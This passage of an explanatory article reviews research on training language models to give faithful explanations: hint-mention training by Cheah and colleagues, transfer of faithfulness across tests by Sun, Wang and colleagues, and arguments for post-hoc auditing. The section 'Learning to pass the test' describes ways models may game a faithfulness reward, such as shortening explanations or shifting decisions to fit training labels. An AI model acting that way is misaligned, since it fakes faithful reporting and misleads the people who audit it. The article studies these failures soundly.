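Before training, the scores were near zero. After training, they rose to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B with inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still did not mention the insertion in their explanations. The paper also gives 0.664 and 0.607 as the results of this yes-or-no test for hints, so one pair may be a copying error.

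The skill transferred well to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but barely to new kinds of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints. Training on hints did not help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer between the two in either direction. A model trained this way may therefore fail to report a kind of influence that was missing from its training.

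### Learning to pass the test

Any reward for faithful explanations can also reward other behavior, so Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways models might earn it without becoming more faithful. They found no sign that the models copied more of the question to be sure of mentioning the insertion. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention it wrongly, but they also tell the reader less.

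A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that the model scored better by changing its decisions to fit the training labels instead of describing its decisions more accurately. Cheah and colleagues set these labels before training, based on which insertions influenced the original model, and did not update them as the model changed. They acknowledge this possibility. They also describe the evaluation inconsistently, in one place as using the trained model's current decisions and in another as using the original model's. If it used the original model's decisions, a high score might show only that the explanations fit that model, not the trained one. Consensus training, which rewards a model when two explanation methods agree, also changes the model it is supposed to explain.

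One safeguard is to train on one test and evaluate on another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They sampled several chains per question, ranked them by one faithfulness test, trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked ones, and then applied the other tests. Four of the tests alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rephrasing it or replacing it with filler. Another makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

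Training on one of the four tampering tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, where chance would give about 36. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on tests of the other type more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Gains on the unlearning test itself were small, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for models trained on it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different things, so an improvement on only one can be misleading.

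### The case for explaining models as they are

Hardly any of the strongest existing language models were trained this way. A bank, a regulator or a safety researcher has to examine the model that people use, and retraining it with masks would produce a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

Built-in explanations also cover only what their designers planned for. Guide Labs fixed its list of concepts before training. If a model learned to rely on a shortcut outside that list, the shortcut would end up among the unnamed concepts or in the remainder, and someone would have to investigate it after training, as with any other model.

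Existing models still need to be examined, but new ones can be trained so that their explanations are easier to check. For a developer with a film classifier, masked fine-tuning takes little extra work and makes deletion a meaningful test of the model that will be deployed. The case for such training is much weaker for large generative models, because Steerling-8B is far behind the strongest models and its word scores still depend on a path that its training did not cover. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot choose how it was trained and must use post-hoc methods, checking their scores against what the model does when the input changes.
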